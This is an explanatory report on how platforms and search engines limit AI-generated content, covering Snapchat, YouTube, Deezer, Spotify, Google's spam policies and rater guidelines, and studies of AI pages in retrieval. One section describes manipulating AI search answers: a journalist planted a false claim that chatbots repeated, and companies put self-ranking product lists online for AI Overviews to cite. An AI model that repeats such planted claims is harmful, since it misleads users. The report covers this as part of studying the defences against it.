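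### Excluding fully AI-made videos and songs

Snapchat's owner, Snap, no longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, the app's public feed of short videos. The rule began around the start of August 2026 and applies even if the creator discloses the use of AI, according to Engadget's *Snapchat is cracking down on AI slop in Spotlight*. In *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight*, Snap says it made the change because low-quality, repetitive AI content was spreading, and admits that "no detection system is perfect".

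The rule exists for reasons of quality but depends on authorship, so an animator who spends a month on a fully AI-generated film cannot have it recommended, whereas a person who films a dull clip on a phone can. Snapchat has meanwhile relaxed one of its tests of originality. Until April 2026, its payment rules excluded "formulaic or unoriginal template-based content". *Snapchat lowers its standards for monetising content* (Duong, 2026) found that the company had deleted those words.

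YouTube made a similar choice for music. On 4 December 2026 it announced limits on payments for AI music (Flynn, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*). According to the announcement, YouTube will exclude "fully AI" tracks from its subscription payouts so that more of the money goes to human artists (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*). It also wants to reduce the spread of "low quality tracks generated by AI" (quoted in Stereogum, 2026, *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music*). The streaming service Tidal had banned AI music altogether a month earlier.

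Protecting musicians' income is a reason to base a rule on who made a song, because a good AI song takes money from the same pool as a bad one. Reducing low quality is a much weaker reason for such a rule. Hutchinson expects questions about which songs YouTube will count as fully AI. A songwriter might write the lyrics and melody, then have a model generate the singing and the instruments. All the sound would be synthetic, but calling the song fully AI would ignore the songwriter's work.

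### Deezer's figures on uploads and fraud

The French streaming service Deezer has published the most detailed figures on AI music. It began detecting AI tracks in early 2025 and labelling them that June. It leaves them in its catalogue but keeps them out of editorial playlists and automatic recommendations. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, an October announcement from the company, reports:

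- Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days.
- These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams.
- Up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.
- From January 2025 to August 2026, Deezer excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from recommendations.

Streaming fraud means playing songs artificially, usually with automated accounts, to collect royalties. Deezer excludes the streams it identifies as manipulated from royalty payments, whoever made the song. Checking for fraud may protect musicians' income more than checking whether a song is AI-generated. Suppose AI tracks get 2% of streams and every stream earns the same amount. Without safeguards, their uploaders would receive €2 of every €100 in royalties. If 85% of those streams are fraudulent, refusing to pay for them would recover €1.70, and excluding the remaining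 AI streams would recover only another €0.30. The real split could be less extreme, because 85% was the maximum and the calculation combines a 2025 fraud figure with a 2026 share of streams.

Upload figures should also not be confused with streaming figures. AI-made tracks can make up half of Deezer's new music on a peak day, but a typical listener hears very few of them. This may be partly because Deezer doesn't recommend the tracks it detects as AI-made.

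Software has to do most of the work of detecting AI music, because listeners are bad at it. In a Deezer-commissioned survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% could not tell AI music from human music when they heard two AI songs and one real one. If people labelled each song separately, random guesses would get all three right about 12.5% of the time, so a 3% success rate would suggest that many listeners took the AI songs for human ones. A report button like LinkedIn's would therefore be of little use for music.

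In August 2025, when Deezer was receiving nearly 30,000 AI tracks a day, its researchers acknowledged that the company's detector could recognise songs from only certain generators, so people could get around it, according to Michigan Public (2025). Deezer now says it has made significant progress in detecting songs from generators the tool was not trained on. The announcement does not include a false positive rate, so outsiders cannot estimate how many human tracks are wrongly removed from recommendations.

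Deezer has not removed AI music or stopped paying for genuine streams of it, and says such steps would need "careful consideration". Before the end of 2026, it plans to let users exclude AI tracks, albums and artists from their search results. In a Deezer survey, 45% of people who stream music wanted such a filter. Pinterest already lets users reduce the amount of AI content in their feeds (Hutchinson, 2026, *Can the apps stop AI slop?*). These controls suit people who object to AI authorship itself and leave the content available to everyone else, but they cannot help musicians whom the detector has labelled by mistake.

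### Spotify's badge for artists

Spotify approaches the problem from the other side by marking artists it trusts. To receive a "Verified by Spotify" badge, an artist's profile must meet three conditions, which Spotify describes:

- Listeners have sought the artist out over a sustained period.
- The artist follows the platform's rules.
- There are signs of a real artist on and off the platform, such as concert dates, merchandise and linked social media accounts.

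Profiles that mainly represent AI-generated artists or AI personas were not eligible at launch. Spotify combines the conditions with human review.

Spotify promised that the badge would cover more than 99% of the artists whom its listeners actively search for, which amounts to hundreds of thousands of artists on a service with millions of profiles. New musicians have no sustained audience, and a composer who works at home may have no concerts or merchandise. Spotify also gives lower priority to "functional music", such as background tracks for sleep or study, even though people make some of it.

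Spotify says that an artist without a badge may still receive one later. But listeners may take a missing badge as a sign of AI and suspect unknown human artists, even though Spotify has not accused those artists of anything.

### Which test does each measure use?

| Measure | What it tests | Consequence | Who could be wrongly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cluster system | Account behaviour, then signs of synthetic spam | Termination | Legitimate channels that appear linked |
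| Spotify's removals | Account behaviour | Removal of tracks | Artists with legitimate duplicates, such as a song on both a single and an album |
| YouTube's payment rule for video | Originality | Loss of payment for the channel | Makers of deliberately uniform series |
| YouTube's survey | User reaction | Still a test | Faceless creators whom viewers take for AI |
| LinkedIn's button | User reaction | Post hidden from the person who reports it, and changes to ranking | Unpopular people and formal writers |
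| Snapchat's Spotlight rule | AI authorship | No recommendations | Makers of careful AI films |
| YouTube's payment rule for music | AI authorship | No subscription payments | Musicians whose work is only partly AI |
| Deezer's labels | AI authorship | A label and no recommendations | Human musicians whom the detector mislabels |
| Spotify's badge | Audience, conduct, and signs of a real artist | No badge | New artists and those who don't perform |

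Platforms need much stronger evidence to close a channel than to withhold a badge or let a user hide a post, because a mistaken termination can end a livelihood, while a missing badge may somewhat reduce trust in an artist. Google's system roughly follows this principle by requiring signs of both coordination and synthetic spam. YouTube's power to stop payment for a whole channel is harder to justify when the evidence is a reviewer's impression of a few videos.

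Combining tests can also reduce mistakes. The bird-table channel looks repetitive, but its owner does not run many copies of it. A spam network that posts thousands of near-identical AI clips would fail the checks for behaviour, originality and authorship. The drawback is lower recall, because a careless creator with one varied channel may fail none of them.

### Companies that also promote AI tools

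Several of these companies encourage people to make the kind of content they are trying to limit. Google develops its own video models, and YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, has compared generative AI's effect on video to the synthesizer's effect on music. He told *Wired*, as quoted in Kapwing's report, that a video is no better or worse for being 75% AI-generated instead of 5%. That view fits YouTube's payment rule for video, but it is hard to reconcile with a music rule that excludes fully AI-generated tracks regardless of quality.

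YouTube earns advertising revenue when people watch popular slop, but advertisers may pay less if their advertisements appear beside it. According to Constantin, some people worry that Google could use the ratings from the viewer survey to train its video models. If it did, viewers who were trying to keep slop out of their feeds would be helping Google make AI video that is harder to recognise. Constantin's report does not establish that Google has used the ratings this way.

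Snap's rule shows a possible conflict more directly. Videos edited or enhanced with Snapchat's own AI tools remain eligible for recommendations, but in its announcement Snap makes no similar promise about other companies' tools. Snap can record when someone uses its own tools but has to guess about the rest, which is a technical argument for treating them differently, though the rule could still favour Snap's products. An outside researcher could check by making the same edits with Snapchat's tools and a competitor's, then comparing how often Spotlight recommends the videos.

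LinkedIn removed "enhance your post", a feature that rewrote members' drafts with AI, and replaced it with one that proofreads them. The old feature conflicted with LinkedIn's request that members report generic AI writing. Hutchinson reports that Instagram also withdrew a feature that let people generate AI images of other users by mentioning their profiles.

Deezer has the opposite commercial interest. It sells its detection technology to the rest of the music industry, and high figures for AI uploads and fraud help advertise it. The figures may well be accurate, but Deezer's detector produced the counts and Deezer decided which streams were fraudulent. Independent researchers would need access to a sample of the tracks and listening records to check either figure.

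## Search ranking and AI-written answers

YouTube and Deezer host the videos and songs they judge, but most pages in a search engine's results are on other people's websites. If a site breaks Google's spam policies, Google can't delete the site's pages, but it can rank them lower or leave them out of its results.

### Google's rule on scaled content abuse

Google's spam policies define scaled content abuse as making large numbers of pages mainly to influence where they rank, instead of to help the people who read them. Such pages typically contain unoriginal material of little or no value, "no matter how it's created". Purpose, quantity and lack of added value therefore count against a site, but the method of production does not. Google gives these examples:

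- Using generative AI to make many pages that add no value for users.
- Copying search results or feeds and disguising the copies with synonyms or translation.
- Joining content from different websites without adding anything.
- Creating several sites to hide how many pages there are.
- Publishing pages that make little sense but contain search keywords.

Google's rule dates from March 2024 and expands an older one on "automatically-generated content", which already permitted automation that was not mainly meant to manipulate rankings. According to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), the company made the change because it was no longer always clear whether low-quality content came purely from automation. Google does not have to determine this to apply the new rule.

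Google's rule solves a problem with the scholarly definitions of slop, which exclude a content farm's thin articles about houseplants if a person wrote them. The rule applies whether people or a model wrote the articles, as long as the farm publishes many of them to attract search traffic.

Purpose is harder to establish. Suppose two websites each publish 5,000 pages about small towns to attract visitors from Google. One lists bus times and clinic hours that its owner collected from local councils. The other repeats the same three paragraphs and changes only the name of the town. The owners' motives may be identical, so in practice the judgment depends on whether the pages are useful. Google doesn't specify how many pages count as "many", but a single unhelpful article is not scaled content abuse, though it may rank badly for other reasons.

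### What Google's human raters do

Google says more than 10,000 search quality raters around the world help it test changes to its search engine. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* describes a common test in which a rater reviews the pages in two sets of results, one from the current version of Google and one from a proposed improvement.

The ratings "don't directly influence ranking", according to Google's guidance on AI content. A rater who gives a page the lowest possible rating does not move that page, but ratings can affect which ranking system Google uses. For example, if raters found 60 worthless pages in 10,000 results from the current system and 40 in 10,000 from a proposed one, Google might adopt the new system, which would then change the positions of millions of pages that no rater had seen.

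PPC Land (2026) reports that the ratings also help train the ranking systems, whereas Google describes them as a way to evaluate those systems. In either case, a rating would affect an individual page only indirectly.

### Effort, originality and added value

The September 2025 edition of Google's public guidelines for raters covers scaled content abuse in section 4.6.5 (Google, 2025). Raters should look at several pages on a site and give the lowest rating if they strongly suspect the practice, even if they can't tell whether AI wrote the pages. The definition is slightly broader than the one in Google's spam policies because it covers making many pages mainly to benefit the site's owner, so raters don't have to decide whether the owner was trying to manipulate rankings.

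Under Section 4.6.6 of Google's guidelines for search quality raters, a page gets the lowest rating if almost all of its main content is copied, paraphrased, reposted or AI-generated with little to no effort, originality or added value. Any effort counts in the page's favour, including work on a useful feature such as a calculator. Google tells raters that the use of generative AI "alone does not determine the level of effort".

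Google's own examples show how this works:

| Page | Google's view |
|---|---|
| A cancer article that opens with a chatbot's remark about its knowledge cutoff and ends mid-sentence | Lowest |
| Repetitive questions and answers about chickens in cold weather, on a site that claims to help senior citizens | Lowest |
| A craft tutorial with "filler" about common supplies above the instructions | Low |
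| An expert's plain-language paraphrase of a government policy | May be valuable |
| Original artwork that someone made with AI and a lot of effort | May be high quality |

Density measures are meant to detect padding like the filler in the craft tutorial. Unlike those measures, raters can consider whether the text helps someone make the craft.

Effort is difficult to see in a finished page. The chatbot's remark reveals the lack of effort in the cancer article, but the page's owner could easily delete it, as a Wikipedia submitter could. Added value is easier to check because a rater can compare the article with others on the same subject. Raters may still disagree, as the copy-editors in Shaib and colleagues' study did about which articles were slop. But when raters suspect scaled content abuse, they can look at the rest of the site, where hundreds of articles built from one template would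 be stronger evidence than one weak article.

### Spam rules for AI answers

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google shows above its ordinary results. AI Mode is a separate, more extensive form of AI search. On 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies apply to AI responses in Search. According to Google's *Latest documentation updates*, it made the change to show that the policies cover all of Search.

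Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reports that Google's definition of spam, which had not previously mentioned AI, now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses". This clarified the existing policy and did not add a new type of violation.

Manipulating AI-written answers was sometimes easy. Gizmodo reports that a BBC journalist got ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to say, falsely, that he had won a hot dog championship in South Dakota. According to PPC Land, companies also discovered that they could publish a list of the best products in their field, put their own first, and have AI Overviews repeat the claim.

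AI Overviews may now rely less on these lists. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that they cited such pages 38% less often. The figure comes from a consultant at a search-marketing company and does not show that the May clarification caused the fall. Rijo also reports that 83% of AI answers citing one of these lists did not mention the company that had ranked itself first.

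Manipulation and slop overlap only partly. One carefully written page with a false claim could make an AI answer wrong without being mass-produced, and thousands of dull pages might never influence an answer. Google (2026) recommends "valuable, unique, non-commodity content" in a guide published on the same day as the clarification. A page that only explains how many centimetres are in a metre would presumably be commodity content, however well written.

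### The 2026 spam updates

A spam update changes the systems that Google uses to detect violations. Google said little about the targets of its summer updates. The June update ran from 24 to 26 June, and Google called it only "a normal spam update" for all languages and locations, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026). The August update ran from 18 to 21 August, with no target named (Google, 2026). Neither announcement mentions AI or gives the number of sites affected.

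Claims that the August update targeted AI content come from the search-marketing trade. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, describes reports that it focused on mass-generated pages. The most detailed evidence is in GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), in which a search consultant examines four unnamed sites that lost visibility:

| Type of site | What the consultant found | Reported loss |
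|---|---|---|
| A subject that could seriously affect people's health, money or safety | Templated pages for many countries, with AI text | Rankings for over 200,000 queries |
| Links to products on Amazon | Pages built by software from Amazon's data, with AI text at the bottom | Rankings for over 14,000 queries |
| Product information | Over 1.5 million pages, mostly templated, plus posts that seemed to come from real users | A drop across the whole site |
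| A "risky niche" | Over 250,000 pages, with links that sent visitors to riskier sites | Lower or lost rankings for nearly 25,000 queries |

These cases fit Google's rule, but they can't show that AI text caused the losses. The consultant reports AI text on only two of the four sites, and both also had large numbers of templated pages. The sites were not a random sample either. The consultant found some by looking for large drops, and other companies got in touch because they had lost traffic.

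A better study would include similar sites that kept their rankings. Finding AI text on 60% of the sites that dropped, for example, would mean little if 60% of the unaffected sites had it too.

Google ran another spam update in September, which took nearly 14 days (Southern, 2026, *Google Completes September 2026 Spam Update After Nearly 14 Days*). In November it began a core update, which changes its ranking systems more generally, and called it a regular one (Southern, 2026, *Google's November 2026 Core Update Starts Rolling Out*). *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) compares the November update with Panda, a 2011 update against thin content, and describes losses in templated sections of websites. A core update can lower a page's rank even if the page breaks no rule, so a drop in November is not evidence of spam.

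### What ranking systems can observe

Ranking systems use signals that often accompany quality, such as links, clicks and similarity to the query, because they can't directly measure whether a page taught its reader anything.

A link may mean that somebody thought a page was worth recommending, or that the page's owner paid for it, which is why Google's policies forbid buying links to improve rankings. A new AI page may have few links of its own, but it can benefit from its site's reputation because Google generally presumes that a new page matches the overall quality of the other pages on its domain. A careless AI article on a respected website therefore starts with an advantage over more careful work on an unknown site.

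Clicks are also an ambiguous sign of quality, because people choose a result by its title, position and a short extract before they have read the page. A model can easily write an appealing title. Behavior after the click is more informative, but someone who leaves after ten seconds may have found the answer or given up.

Similarity to the query is the easiest of these signals for a writer to control. A widely used formula called BM25 scores a page by the query words it contains. With common settings, and for a page of average length, the score is:

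score = Σ r × 2.2f / (f + 1.2)

Here f is the number of times the page uses a word, r is a weight that is larger for rarer words, and the sum covers every word in the query. Suppose a query contains three equally rare words. A page that uses all three once scores 3r, while a page that uses one of them ten times scores about 1.96r, because each repetition adds less than the one before. Covering the vocabulary of a subject therefore raises the score more than repeating one keyword, and a language model does this naturally when it writes a general article. BM25 does not measure whether the article is true or adds anything to the pages already online.

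### What happened when AI pages joined the results

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), researchers at the South Korean search company Naver, tested how AI pages perform when pages are ranked by similarity. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, the collection of web searches that Shaib and colleagues also used, and collected ten pages for each from Google's results.

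GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, then wrote 20 new pages for each question. For each page, it combined randomly chosen originals into a coherent article, with instructions to act as a search-marketing specialist and include some of the originals' distinctive keywords. The researchers added the new pages one at a time to each question's ten originals, until AI pages made up 67% of the pool.

Two rankers chose the top ten pages for each question. One used BM25, and the other used GPT-5-nano to judge relevance. GPT-5-nano then wrote an answer from the chosen pages, and a larger model checked it against the answer in the dataset.

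| AI share of the pool | AI share of top ten (BM25) | AI share of top ten (GPT-5-nano) | Correct answers (BM25) | Correct answers (GPT-5-nano) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

At the last stage, 81% of the pages BM25 showed were AI pages, but much of that share came from the makeup of the pool. Picking pages at random would have given 67%, so BM25 added about 14 percentage points. Even so, an AI page had about a 40% chance of reaching the top ten, compared with 19% for an original.

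The model that ranked the pages had also written the AI ones, so it might have ranked text in its own style higher. That can't fully explain the AI pages' advantage, because BM25, which only counts words, also ranked them higher. The keywords that GPT-5-nano took from the originals probably helped the AI pages with both rankers.

Answers stayed about as accurate because about 67% of the AI pages were correct, compared with 52% of the originals. An article that combines several pages has more chances to include the right fact than any one of them. Despite being more accurate, the AI pages fit Google's example of combining content from other sites without adding value.

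Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" because accuracy holds up while the variety of sources collapses. Their concern is reasonable. If eight pages all rewrite the same two originals, a reader may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, and an error in one original could spread to several results. However, the study counted AI pages and did not measure how many independent sources remained. It also treated Google's original results as free of AI content without checking who wrote them.

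The pages competed without links, clicks or a spam filter, so the experiment cannot predict how many AI pages Google would show. Its main finding is that similarity and answer accuracy can both look good while rewritten material displaces its sources.

### How the rankers handled false pages

A separate test used AI pages meant to mislead. GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait articles without seeing the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones. Only 38% of these pages were correct.

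BM25 put some of them in the top ten, where they made up 14% of results when they were a third of the pool, 24% when they were half, and 19% when they were two-thirds. With GPT-5-nano as the ranker, their share never reached 0.1%.

Yu and colleagues say the model detected and suppressed low-quality pages. But it may have rejected them partly because they were less relevant, since their writer had not seen the originals. Changing only the facts in the earlier, well-optimised articles would better test whether a ranker can detect falsehoods.

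The model that wrote the answers was another safeguard, since false pages made up at most 0.5% of the pages it cited, even when BM25 supplied them. Accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, and chance could explain some of that drop. People who read the search results themselves would not have this protection. Yu and colleagues also note that using a language model to rank pages is often too expensive for a large search engine.

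### How common are AI pages?

Bestvater and colleagues found that more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship in July 2026. The recent web is therefore closer to the experiment's 33% stage than to its 67% stage. The share across all pages, including older ones, is probably lower.

The share of AI pages on the web can differ greatly from the share that people see, as with Deezer's uploads and streams. An estimate of how common AI pages are in search therefore has to come from the search results themselves.

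In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) took this approach with AI search tools, submitting 712 English-language questions to ChatGPT with web search, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 432 questions about politics and health came from a 2025 collection of real conversations with AI search tools. The other 280, about the environment, came from people who used a climate chatbot in 2023. The researchers removed questions that focused on countries other than the United States.

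The four tools cited 26,266 different pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos could extract the text of 19,154 and ran it through the AI detector Pangram, which labelled 3,056 of them, or 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The tools differed considerably:

| Tool | Different pages cited | Share identified as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 6,007 | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 5,168 | 14.7% |
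| Perplexity | 5,636 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 10,453 | 7.3% |

ChatGPT's 7.3% share is probably an underestimate, because the researchers divided the 765 AI pages they found among its citations by all 10,453 pages, including those whose text they could not extract.

The overall figure of 16% may also be too low. To check Pangram, the researchers collected 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI content. Pangram missed 31% of them, although it made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 newly generated ones. If it missed AI pages at the same rate in the audit and never flagged a human page, the true share would be about 23% (16 / 0.69). That estimate assumes AI wrote all 105 articles, which the researchers could not confirm.

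Most of the AI pages came from websites that the tools seldom cited. The 25 most-cited sites, including Wikipedia, received 24% of all citations but accounted for 3% of the AI pages. A company that wanted to reduce citations of AI pages would therefore have to assess thousands of minor sites.

The audit measured authorship, not quality, so the 16% should not be read as the share of slop. The sites with the most flagged pages included PubMed Central, an American government archive of research papers, where an author may have used AI to polish a sound study, and a site whose operators describe it as an "AI-powered research tool" and admit that it is not perfect. The 16% also can't show whether these tools favour AI pages, because the pool of pages they could have cited is unknown and includes many from before ChatGPT.

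### Effects on legitimate publishers

Slop can harm publishers by taking their places in search results. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the original pages held all ten places at the start and about two at the end, displaced by AI-rewritten versions of themselves. A real publisher displaced this way would lose visitors to the copies. The experiment was a simulation, so it shows how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

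Some publishers try to protect their work by blocking the software that AI companies use to collect pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research that found reputable news sites do this more often than sites that spread misinformation. This may be sensible for each publisher, but it could leave AI search tools with worse sources. Few of the 25 sites that the tools in the audit cited most were news organisations.

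Enforcement can also affect good material. About 85% of the indexed pages on the product-information site in GSQi's case study were templated, but the site also had contributions that seemed to come from real users. The August update reduced the whole site's visibility, so those contributions lost readers too. Recovery usually takes months, even after the owner removes the offending pages. When a site receives a manual action, meaning a penalty after human review, Google promises to notify the owner and let them request reconsideration. That promise does not cover drops in visibility caused by its automated systems.

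Google's site reputation policy addresses a related problem, in which a trusted website hosts outside companies' pages, such as casino advertisements, mainly because its good standing will help them rank. The European Commission opened an investigation into the policy in November 2025, according to PPC Land. In August 2026 Google adopted a narrower remedy in the European Economic Area. It is lifting earlier manual penalties there, and it may now rank the section hosting those pages separately from the rest of the site.

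This change is not proof that Google had treated publishers unfairly, and the policy applies whether people or software wrote the pages. But ranking a site's sections separately could also help with scaled content abuse, because templated pages would lose the benefit of the site's reputation while users' contributions could keep their rank.

The number of legitimate sites that lose visibility by mistake is harder to establish. Consultants see only the owners who ask for help, and some of those owners may not recognise their own pages as spam. An independent estimate would need a random sample of sites that dropped in search rankings after an update and a similar sample of sites that did not. Reviewers could then judge the pages without knowing which group they came from.
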